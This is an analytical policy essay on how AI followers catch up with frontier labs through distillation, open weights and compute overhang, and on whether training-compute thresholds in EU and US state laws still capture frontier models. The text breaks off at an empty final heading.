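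Retraining still requires chips, researchers and some idea of what works. The leader's success often provides that idea. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and that several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a follower that learned the leader's methods on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Leaders also copy from followers, particularly those that publish their work.

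Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is much cheaper. According to Ho, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), a translated essay by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, includes a price comparison that implies about $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000 and 100 billion would cost $2.5 million.

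The benefit a follower gets for this money varies a lot. Distilling R1 into existing Qwen models reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and by orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Ho guesses that the saving for broad capability is several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it. Small models also can't acquire all of the larger model's capability. On a harder mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, while its distilled versions scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 per cent with 7 billion and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion.

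Distillation replaces only part of training. A follower still needs a decent model to start from, and probably its own reinforcement learning. It also needs the leader to keep selling access to a model worth copying.

Open weights give users the entire model and let them change it. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. But users still depend on developers to publish the next model, and Ho describes companies changing their positions on openness. Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success, Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, and Meta has retreated from its earlier enthusiasm for open ones.

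Someone who steals a model's weights gets a copy of the finished model, possibly one that the developer has never released. The cost of the theft depends on how well the developer protects the weights and has little to do with the cost of training. The thief still needs chips to run the model and doesn't get the data, experimental records or staff needed to build a successor. If rivals would have matched the model within a year anyway, the thief's advantage lasts about a year.

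### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates measure how long ago the leaders had a model as good as a follower's. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the eight-month figure in the table, which comes from CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes an estimate for cyber skills published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for the same field.

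| Comparison | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General capability | 4 |
| Open behind closed, mid-2026 (AISI) | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 |
| Open behind closed, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese behind American, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | General capability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American, April 2026 (CAISI) | General capability | about 8 |
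| Kimi K3 behind American, July 2026 (scaling01) | General capability | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This method counts a near-tie as catching up. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI suspects that its figure is too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best models.

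AISI compared models on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. The open model GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell somewhere between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It is still somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps, than on the narrow tests.

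How far behind a model appears can depend more on the choice of benchmark than on the choice of model. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The lag was about three times as long on the Epoch index, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the latest American ones on cyber tasks.

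All of these figures are backward-looking, so estimating how long a lead will last takes a forecast. scaling01 extrapolated the Chinese trend and found that it would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model in April 2026. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone give a lag of about nine months. The backward-looking estimate misses this lag because Kimi K3 was nowhere near the level of Mythos Preview, so the estimate left out the newest and largest American advance.

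Other estimates of China's lag in 2026 mostly fall between six and nine months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire puts it at six to eight months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that it could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

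Capabilities also reach ordinary computers fairly quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Azhar and Petrovic ran a five-gigabyte Qwen model on a Mac. But Epoch AI's finding is about benchmark scores, and the distilled versions of R1 show how much ability a model can lose as it shrinks. The best open models are also getting harder to run at home. McGuire notes that Kimi K3, unlike earlier Chinese models, needs specialised chips in a data centre.

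### What cheap models cost to use

Meta's Muse Ember was the cheapest model at its level on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, and it costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder. An American company with abundant compute made both models, so low prices don't require Chinese engineering, open weights or training on the outputs of other developers' models. Ember's low price also doesn't show that it was cheap to train.

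Many customers don't need a frontier model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief Raffi Krikorian describes frontier AI as excessive for everyday work and puts the saving at up to 50 times for many routine tasks. Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, provides a more careful figure. Its co-founder says in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) that Chinese models handled about 75 per cent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

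Free weights don't guarantee low prices, because they save users the cost of training a very large model but not the cost of running it. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for Kimi K3, more than some versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists their examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

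The chairs' examples are companies that use AI in their products, not companies trying to become frontier developers. Open weights save them money and give them more bargaining power with the leading labs.

### Better engineering or borrowed answers?

China's labs trail America's by only about half a year despite having far less compute, which American officials mostly credit to distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation from American models. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also alleged that distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it reported as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

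In February, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described attempts to extract their models' abilities, according to Just Security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House warning in April. Anthropic has given the most detailed numbers. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are one company's allegations about its rivals, and outsiders haven't verified them.

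If the counts are right, they support the claim that distillation is "the core" much better for some companies than for others. MiniMax may have taken 100 billion tokens over 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it took to distil R1. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other American labs, and the counts are minimums. A modest number of exchanges can also be valuable if the stronger model grades the weaker one's work. But these numbers don't explain how DeepSeek built some of China's best models.

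Analysts who emphasise efficiency can point to specific inventions. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the cost of *attention*, the mechanism that relates each piece of text to all the others, by an order of magnitude. In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced a version of attention that needs more than 93 per cent less memory. Azhar and Petrovic report that Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group adopted it within about a year. Labs with few chips had good reason to look for such savings, and they shared the ones they found.

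Azhar and Petrovic also try to measure the total effect. They estimate that China has an eighth of America's deployed AI compute and that its labs could train with about as much compute as American labs had in mid-2023. Their reading of scaling laws implies that Chinese models should be at least two years behind. Since the actual lag is six to eight months, they conclude that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as expected.

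That estimate is a residual, so distillation and smuggled chips would count as efficiency too. It also assumes that training methods stay about equally efficient over time, which makes the expected lag too long. Suppose a leader has R times a follower's compute, both use equally good methods, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. The follower is then where the leader was *t* years ago:

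t = ln(R) ÷ ln(G)

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and an eightfold compute gap produces a lag of nine months. If methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold and the lag is six months. The observed lag is therefore about what one would expect from the national compute figures, even if Chinese methods are no better than American ones and nobody distils models.

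However, no Chinese lab has the whole country's compute. Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so on average more than 20 times as much as each. A 20-fold gap should mean a lag of nine or 13 months. If a lab with that gap is only seven months behind, it must make up a factor of two to four in some other way, and more if the leaders' training compute has been growing more slowly recently. Distillation would be enough if Ho's guess of a several-fold gain is right. So would modestly better engineering, or chips missing from the official figures. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

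The models' own behavior is at best suggestive evidence of distillation. McGuire mentions that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes like Claude Fable, but a model could pick up some of that from Claude's output on the public web. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the model's weak cyber results as support for the distillation claim, but a lab that focused on popular public benchmarks might get the same results without distillation. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese labs have made real engineering gains and that benchmarks can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

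Distillation probably explains a meaningful part of how closely some Chinese labs follow the leaders, but calling it "the core" is hard to defend for all six labs. Even without distillation, the general spread of methods would keep a well-funded follower within about a year of them.

### Would the followers keep up if the leaders stopped?

Of the three cost assumptions, these lags fit *costly to lead, cheap to follow*. Companies with a small fraction of the leaders' compute match their capabilities within months, but modest compute hasn't been enough to lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Following is cheap only relative to leading, since Moonshot and Z.ai still need large clusters and skilled staff. Only those who download the finished model get the capability really cheaply.

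How much the followers depend on the leaders matters most if the leaders slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the current lag doesn't measure this dependence. It divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and an American-derived part, which includes distillation, smuggled compute and help from American models. If American labs paused, the home-grown part would keep improving. mtslive, in *America First*, thinks distillation doesn't explain all of Kimi K3 but considers it very plausible that slowing the American labs would also slow open models elsewhere.

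Distillation and theft depend completely on the leader, because they can't produce a capability that nobody has built. Downloading depends on whoever publishes the weights, often a follower that itself relies partly on the leader. Retraining depends on the leader least. Followers already know that today's frontier is possible and roughly how to get there, so they would probably reach it even if the leaders stopped tomorrow. To go further, they would have to run the failed experiments themselves, with much less compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, therefore argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, rather than a research lead of a few months.

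McGuire worries that American companies won't be able to justify spending many billions on training if competitors can copy the results for free. That hasn't happened yet. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August 2026, while much of the alleged distillation was going on, so customers were evidently still paying for a lead of a few months. If they stopped, the leaders could keep their best models for themselves or selected customers. That would make distillation harder, but the leaders would lose much of the revenue that pays for the next model.

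## What if a breakthrough arrives when many already own the chips?

Followers have mostly caught up gradually, as methods improved and copies spread. They could catch up much faster if a single discovery cut the compute that frontier AI requires, because organisations that have never built a frontier model already own millions of AI chips. *Compute overhang* is existing compute that a better method could suddenly make far more useful. An overhang could produce new leaders quickly, but their number would be limited by how chip ownership is divided. On rough assumptions, a discovery that cut the compute requirement tenfold might add a dozen or so organisations to the handful that can build frontier models today.

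### How the number of leaders could jump

Suppose that training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips for a hundred days, and that five companies own that many. A video platform owns 15,000 chips for recommending clips, and a national laboratory owns 12,000 for simulating the weather, so neither has enough to train one. Then a researcher publishes a method that achieves the same capability with a tenth of the compute, which reduces the requirement to 10,000 chips. The platform and the laboratory already own enough.

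Ho estimates that efficiency may improve tenfold in an ordinary year, but this happens through many small improvements, while the leaders build larger models. In the example, the breakthrough means that everyone with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips suddenly has enough. A government watching chip sales would get no warning, because the owners bought their chips years earlier for other reasons.

The chips could already be in use for other work. The video platform would have to show its users worse recommendations for three months, but it might accept that to get a frontier model.

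### From many copies to many owners

The idea of an overhang began as an argument about speed. Some researchers expected cheap, powerful hardware to lead to human-level AI within a few decades. Critics replied that people could have fast computers and still not know how to program an intelligent machine. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would follow if the critics were right and software was the main obstacle.

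Sandberg summarised the answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford. That leaves little computing power to run more copies, so further progress can go only about as fast as hardware grows. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find them, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions. The transition should therefore be fairly gradual if human-level AI arrives early, and sharp if it arrives late.

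The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term *hardware overhang* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he gives it as one reason AI might go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. As soon as one such system exists, there would probably be many.

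An overhang can create new leaders only if many organisations have enough chips and obtain the new method. If one company held all the world's chips, an overhang would let it run millions of copies of its AI without creating any competitors.

### Who owns the installed base

The *installed base* is all the AI chips already in place, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation.

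Most of the chips belong to the *hyperscalers*, the companies with the largest data centre businesses. The breakdown below combines figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) with Epoch AI's estimate for China, as quoted in the chip industry newsletter *Weekly*.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
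| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 9 million | about 46% |
| Chinese companies together | about 1.2 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | between 4 and 5 million | just under 25% |

The last row includes the roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents in SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centres and those of smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't fully break down this group, even though it includes most of the potential newcomers.

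Ownership has become more concentrated. The five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies' holdings nearly quintupled over the same period, from about 244,000 H100-equivalents, but their share of the world total fell. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of total performance had grown rapidly while the share held by governments and universities shrank. A video platform is therefore a more realistic newcomer than a national laboratory.

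China's share looks larger by location than by ownership. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 10 per cent of AI compute has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Counting them would raise China's share of ownership to about 9 per cent.

The later a breakthrough arrives, the more AI chips will already be available to use it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. It reports that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than the median estimate for any AI lab's entire fleet nine months earlier.

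But by then the leading companies may be using more of those chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20 per cent, and whose compute grows a third faster than the world's, have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, but even a few more years of it would leave potential newcomers with a much smaller share.

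### How many owners would clear a lower bar?

A simple model shows how the division of chips affects the number of new leaders. Suppose the number of owners with at least *x* chips is

N(x) = A × x^(−a)

Here *A* is a constant and *a* determines how quickly the number of owners falls as the bar rises. A method that is *k* times as efficient lowers the bar from *x* to *x/k*, so the number of able owners becomes

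N(x/k) = A × (x/k)^(−a) = k^a × N(x)

The table starts with five able owners. The exponents are illustrative.

| Gain in efficiency (k) | Exponent (a) | Multiplier (k^a) | Able owners afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 500 |

The real distribution of chips rules out the largest of these numbers. Suppose the threshold is a fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents, a little less than Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and only the five hyperscalers own that many. With an exponent of 1, the model predicts that the largest owner has 5 million, which matches Google, and that the top five have 11.4 million in total, not far below the real 14.2 million. But it also predicts that the next 45 owners have 11.1 million in total, while everyone outside the top five actually has only about 5.8 million.

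An exponent of 0.5 fits the smaller owners better but fits the largest ones badly, since it would give Google more chips than exist in the world. Several very large owners actually hold similar amounts, and those below them hold relatively little. If the formula applies only below the top five, an exponent of about 0.56 makes the smaller owners' holdings add up to 5.8 million. A tenfold gain would then raise the number of able owners from 5 to about 18, and a hundredfold gain to about 65.

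These numbers depend on how the unidentified owners divide their chips, but the total sets an upper limit. Even if every chip outside the hyperscalers belonged to an owner with exactly 100,000, only 58 more owners would meet a 100,000-chip threshold.

Developers that don't own chips could still lead by renting them. After a hundredfold gain, 10,000 H100s would be enough, and renting them for a year would cost $130 million to $260 million at the prices used earlier. Thousands of companies could afford that, but they couldn't all do it at once. A rush of new customers would also push up prices, which had already risen by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. And cloud companies would still decide who gets the chips, so they could refuse newcomers or favour their own labs.

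### Why owning the chips may not be enough

The largest chip owners could use the same method to get better models from their compute (the performance effect), so newcomers would match the old frontier while the leaders trained something better. The newcomers' best chance of leading would be in the few months before the leaders finished their next training runs, unless additional compute no longer made much difference.

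The method might also stay secret. A company that found a way to do the same work with a hundredth of the compute would have little reason to publish it, and could use its own chips to pull further ahead. It could probably rent other owners' chips too. If its models earned far more per chip than anyone else's, it could outbid other customers, and many owners would make more money by renting to it than by competing with it.

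SpaceXAI, which owns two of the largest AI data centres ever built, has already made a similar choice. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. SpaceXAI still develops its own models, but it evidently decided that a competitor could make better use of many of its chips. This counts against the view that chip owners become leaders by default.

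Newcomers would also need people who could make the method work. The number of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier is still fairly small, as Barnett points out, and most chip owners employ few or none of them. A published method rarely includes every detail, so a new team would have to run its own experiments before risking a large training run. These experiments would use up some of the time and compute the method was supposed to save.

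Most chips also already have profitable work. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates in mid-2025 suggested that Meta used about half of its own to choose posts and advertisements. The think tank IFP notes that American hyperscalers already say they lack the compute to meet demand for their cloud services. An owner that took 20,000 chips away from customers for a hundred days would lose $72 million to $144 million in rent, and some of those customers would leave. A company that expected to build a frontier model would gladly accept those losses, but one that expected to rank eighteenth might not.

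Some of the chips are also poorly suited to training. The H100-equivalent measures only a chip's peak speed at one kind of arithmetic. It doesn't show whether an owner's chips are in one building with fast connections or scattered across dozens of sites to answer users' questions.

### How a method could spread

Rivals can sometimes work out a secret method, as they did within months of OpenAI releasing o1. If the method were published in full, anyone who owned spare chips could start using it at once.

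Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Meta recruited heavily for its new AI lab in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Meta already had plenty of chips, so it was presumably paying for skills and ideas it lacked. But poaching favours rich companies. The owner of 12,000 chips would struggle to hire even one of the few dozen experts who could bring a secret to Meta.

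AI systems could help smaller owners more. A coding agent that turns a short description into working training code would reduce the need for scarce engineers, and TasteVal suggests models can already choose experiments well for a few hundred dollars. Automated research might also produce the breakthrough, but the leaders would probably find it first because they have the strongest models and the most compute to run them.

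A simple method is the most likely to spread quickly. An idea that fits in one sentence can leak in a conversation, whereas a hundredfold gain made up of many separate tricks would be much harder to copy. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured progress up to 2023 to a single published design, the Transformer, so a simple breakthrough has a precedent. But researchers published the Transformer in 2017, when they had much less commercial reason to keep it secret.

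### What DeepSeek's models showed

DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) are the closest thing to a recent test. V3 was a strong general model, and R1 was a reasoning model built on it. DeepSeek published the weights of both and explained many of its methods.

V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with American export controls. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, according to Josephson. That is about 11 times as many. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, V3's run comes to $5.6 million, the figure that DeepSeek reported and newspapers around the world repeated.

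V3's reported cost left out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. The total would be about $24 million if the final run took the same share of research compute as at MiniMax, or $56 million if it took the same share as at OpenAI. The reported cost also left out buying the chips. Completing the run in two months takes about 1,900 of them, which would cost $58 million at $30,000 per H800, the price in Epoch AI's sales data.

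Many people concluded that frontier AI no longer needed huge amounts of compute. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, as investors worried that developers would buy fewer chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued instead that companies respond to efficiency gains by spending more on training, because a more intelligent system is so valuable. Josephson argued that DeepSeek had shown that better algorithms could bring real progress on restricted hardware, but that the most important of its methods work best at large scale, so companies with more chips would benefit from them too.

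Amodei was right about spending. Hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70 per cent in 2025, and by the following spring chips were so scarce that rental prices rose sharply.

Epoch AI's sales data imply that Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s in 2023, nearly all of them to Chinese companies. Training DeepSeek's V3 takes about 1,160 of these chips for a hundred days, so together they could have trained a hundred such models at once. Unless one company bought almost all of them, several others had enough hardware to build V3 before DeepSeek did. They probably lacked the methods, the skill or the conviction that it would work.

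After DeepSeek published its methods, other Chinese labs adopted them and quickly caught up with it. This closely resembles the deconcentration we would expect from an overhang, except that it happened behind the frontier. Even DeepSeek, which started the scare, had not become a leader by 2026.

This single case is imperfect and can't settle the question. The 11-fold difference overstates the breakthrough if Meta used more compute than it needed, and distillation may have contributed to DeepSeek's results. V3 was also behind the frontier when it came out, so it didn't test the leaders' position. A hundredfold gain at the frontier could have a different outcome. Still, no new leader emerged, even though conditions for one were unusually good, with published methods, free weights and plenty of chips at other companies.

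### Would a limit on training build up an overhang?

Overhang is also a common objection to pausing AI development. If governments stop large training runs while factories keep making chips, the chips will accumulate. When the pause ends, or someone breaks it, developers could make several years of progress in one jump, and society would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

Suppose governments cap the largest training run at its present size for three years. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it will be about 18 times larger when the cap ends. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, effective compute grows by another factor of 27. The first unrestricted run could then use about 475 times as much effective compute as the last one before the cap. About five times as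 many owners would also have enough chips for a run of the capped size, if every owner's holdings grew at the same rate and the exponent of 0.56 still applied.

The usual reply is that governments can cap chip production too. The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the past 12 months, so manufacturers made about 62 per cent of it in that time. If production stayed at that level for the next three years, the stock would grow 2.8-fold instead of 18-fold, and the jump at the end would be 77-fold instead of 475-fold. Stopping production would cut the jump to 27-fold, all from better methods. A cap on chips would therefore remove much of the overhang, but removing the rest would require limits on research.

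The plan Barnett analyses combines several of these measures. It would move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips closely and restrict research that makes dangerous training cheaper. It would not limit the number of chips, so an overhang would still build up, though in places where inspectors could see it. A production cap should be practical if tracking is, since both depend on the small number of factories that can make advanced chips, and Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. But states that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it starts, creating the kind of hidden overhang the plan is meant to prevent.

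A cap on chip production would be highly disruptive, because the same chips train new models and run existing ones. It would restrict services that a pause on training was never meant to stop. In 2010, Sandberg considered slowing Moore's law to protect against a late, sharp transition, but asked who would want to do it. Today, chip companies, their customers and their investors would have strong reasons to resist.

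The objection also assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate. Some of their spending is a bet on more capable models, and a credible pause would make that bet less attractive. But companies also need chips to run existing models, so they would probably keep buying them, though more slowly.

Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they raised the permitted size of a training run threefold every six months, developers would take almost three years to use up a 475-fold overhang, and regulators could test each generation of models before allowing the next. This works only if the limit holds throughout. If a government withdrew from the agreement in the third year, its developers could immediately use all the chips and better methods available to them.

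## Do rules triggered by training compute still catch the right models?

Governments have not yet capped the size of training runs, but some place extra legal duties on developers whose models exceed a certain FLOP total, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. These *training-compute thresholds* made sense when the most capable models were also those with the largest training runs, but that is no longer reliably true. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American state laws. Europe's threshold of 10^25 is low enough for a well-funded start-up to exceed.

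### What the laws require

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish transparency reports, report safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
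| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Report large training runs to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

A model above the EU's compute threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that officials know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, so the law lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies ways to check it. The threshold therefore determines which companies' evidence officials see.

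New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the three state laws with a federal draft and finds that all four share a core of safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting.

### How a fixed number goes out of date

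As budgets grow and chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed any fixed compute threshold. Training GPT-4 took about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so in 2023 only models near the frontier exceeded it. The largest models of 2026 probably took about 130 times the threshold, and the forecast for 2028 is 2,000 times. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP now costs only $12 million to $24 million.

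In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25, or about 13 a year since GPT-4's release. Reaching even the low end of the forecast would take about 20 a year through 2028. The high end for 10^26 looks doubtful now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with smaller training runs.

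At the same time, better methods let developers build more capable models without reaching the threshold. At the rates given earlier, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the EU's threshold in seven months to about two years. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 already came close to GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its training compute was probably below even that threshold.

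Changing the threshold can't both exclude ordinary models and include all the ones that people worry about. Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari describes, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. That would spare many ordinary models, but it would also remove the presumption from most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. A threshold low enough to include Kimi K2.5 would also cover many models that nobody worries about.

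Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a model is above the compute threshold. One earlier comparison implies that training GPT-5 took about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and another implies about 10^26.

### Capability that training FLOP doesn't measure

Reasoning models improve partly through reinforcement learning, which a count of training FLOP can include, and partly by computing for longer when they answer, which it can't. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice attach no duties to inference. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally require 10^26 training FLOP might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The numbers are illustrative, and the rate at which inference can replace training varies by task.

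Making many attempts at a single problem can be cheap. If DeepSeek-R1 makes 1,000 attempts at a question, each 10,000 tokens long, it performs roughly 7 × 10^17 operations. That takes about 35 minutes on one AI chip running at 35 per cent of its peak speed, and costs $1 to $2 in rent. Doing this for a million questions would take almost a fifth of the compute used to train the model. Someone looking for one serious software flaw can therefore easily afford it, but a company answering millions of customers can't do it for every question. Repeated attempts help most when correct answers are easy to recognise, as they often are in mathematics and programming.

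Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, since the compute used to train the teacher model normally isn't counted. *Scaffolding*, which connects a model to tools and memory so that it can work through long tasks, can add a lot of capability with no training. Apart from heavy inference, most of the ways around compute thresholds that Pistillo and Villalobos identify in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) involve building on an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

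Lawmakers can close part of that gap by adding up the compute from every stage. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a start-up might then count as a frontier developer if it slightly modifies someone else's open-weight model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

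### A first filter or the wrong measure?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. It is also easy to calculate, and outsiders can in principle verify it.

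On this view, a false alarm does little harm as long as the first requirement is light. If 100 developers have to notify a regulator and 90 of them hear nothing more, those 90 have lost some time to paperwork. The argument is weaker when crossing the threshold immediately triggers expensive audits.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always bring more risk. Thresholds also ignore how people use a model after training.

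Hooker's criticism has become more convincing since 2024. A first filter can be useful even if it raises many false alarms, but it shouldn't miss the models it is meant to find, and a threshold of 10^26 now misses several of them. The EU's lower threshold still works fairly well for the leading companies, but less well for followers, which can get within months of the frontier while staying below the threshold.

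### Other triggers

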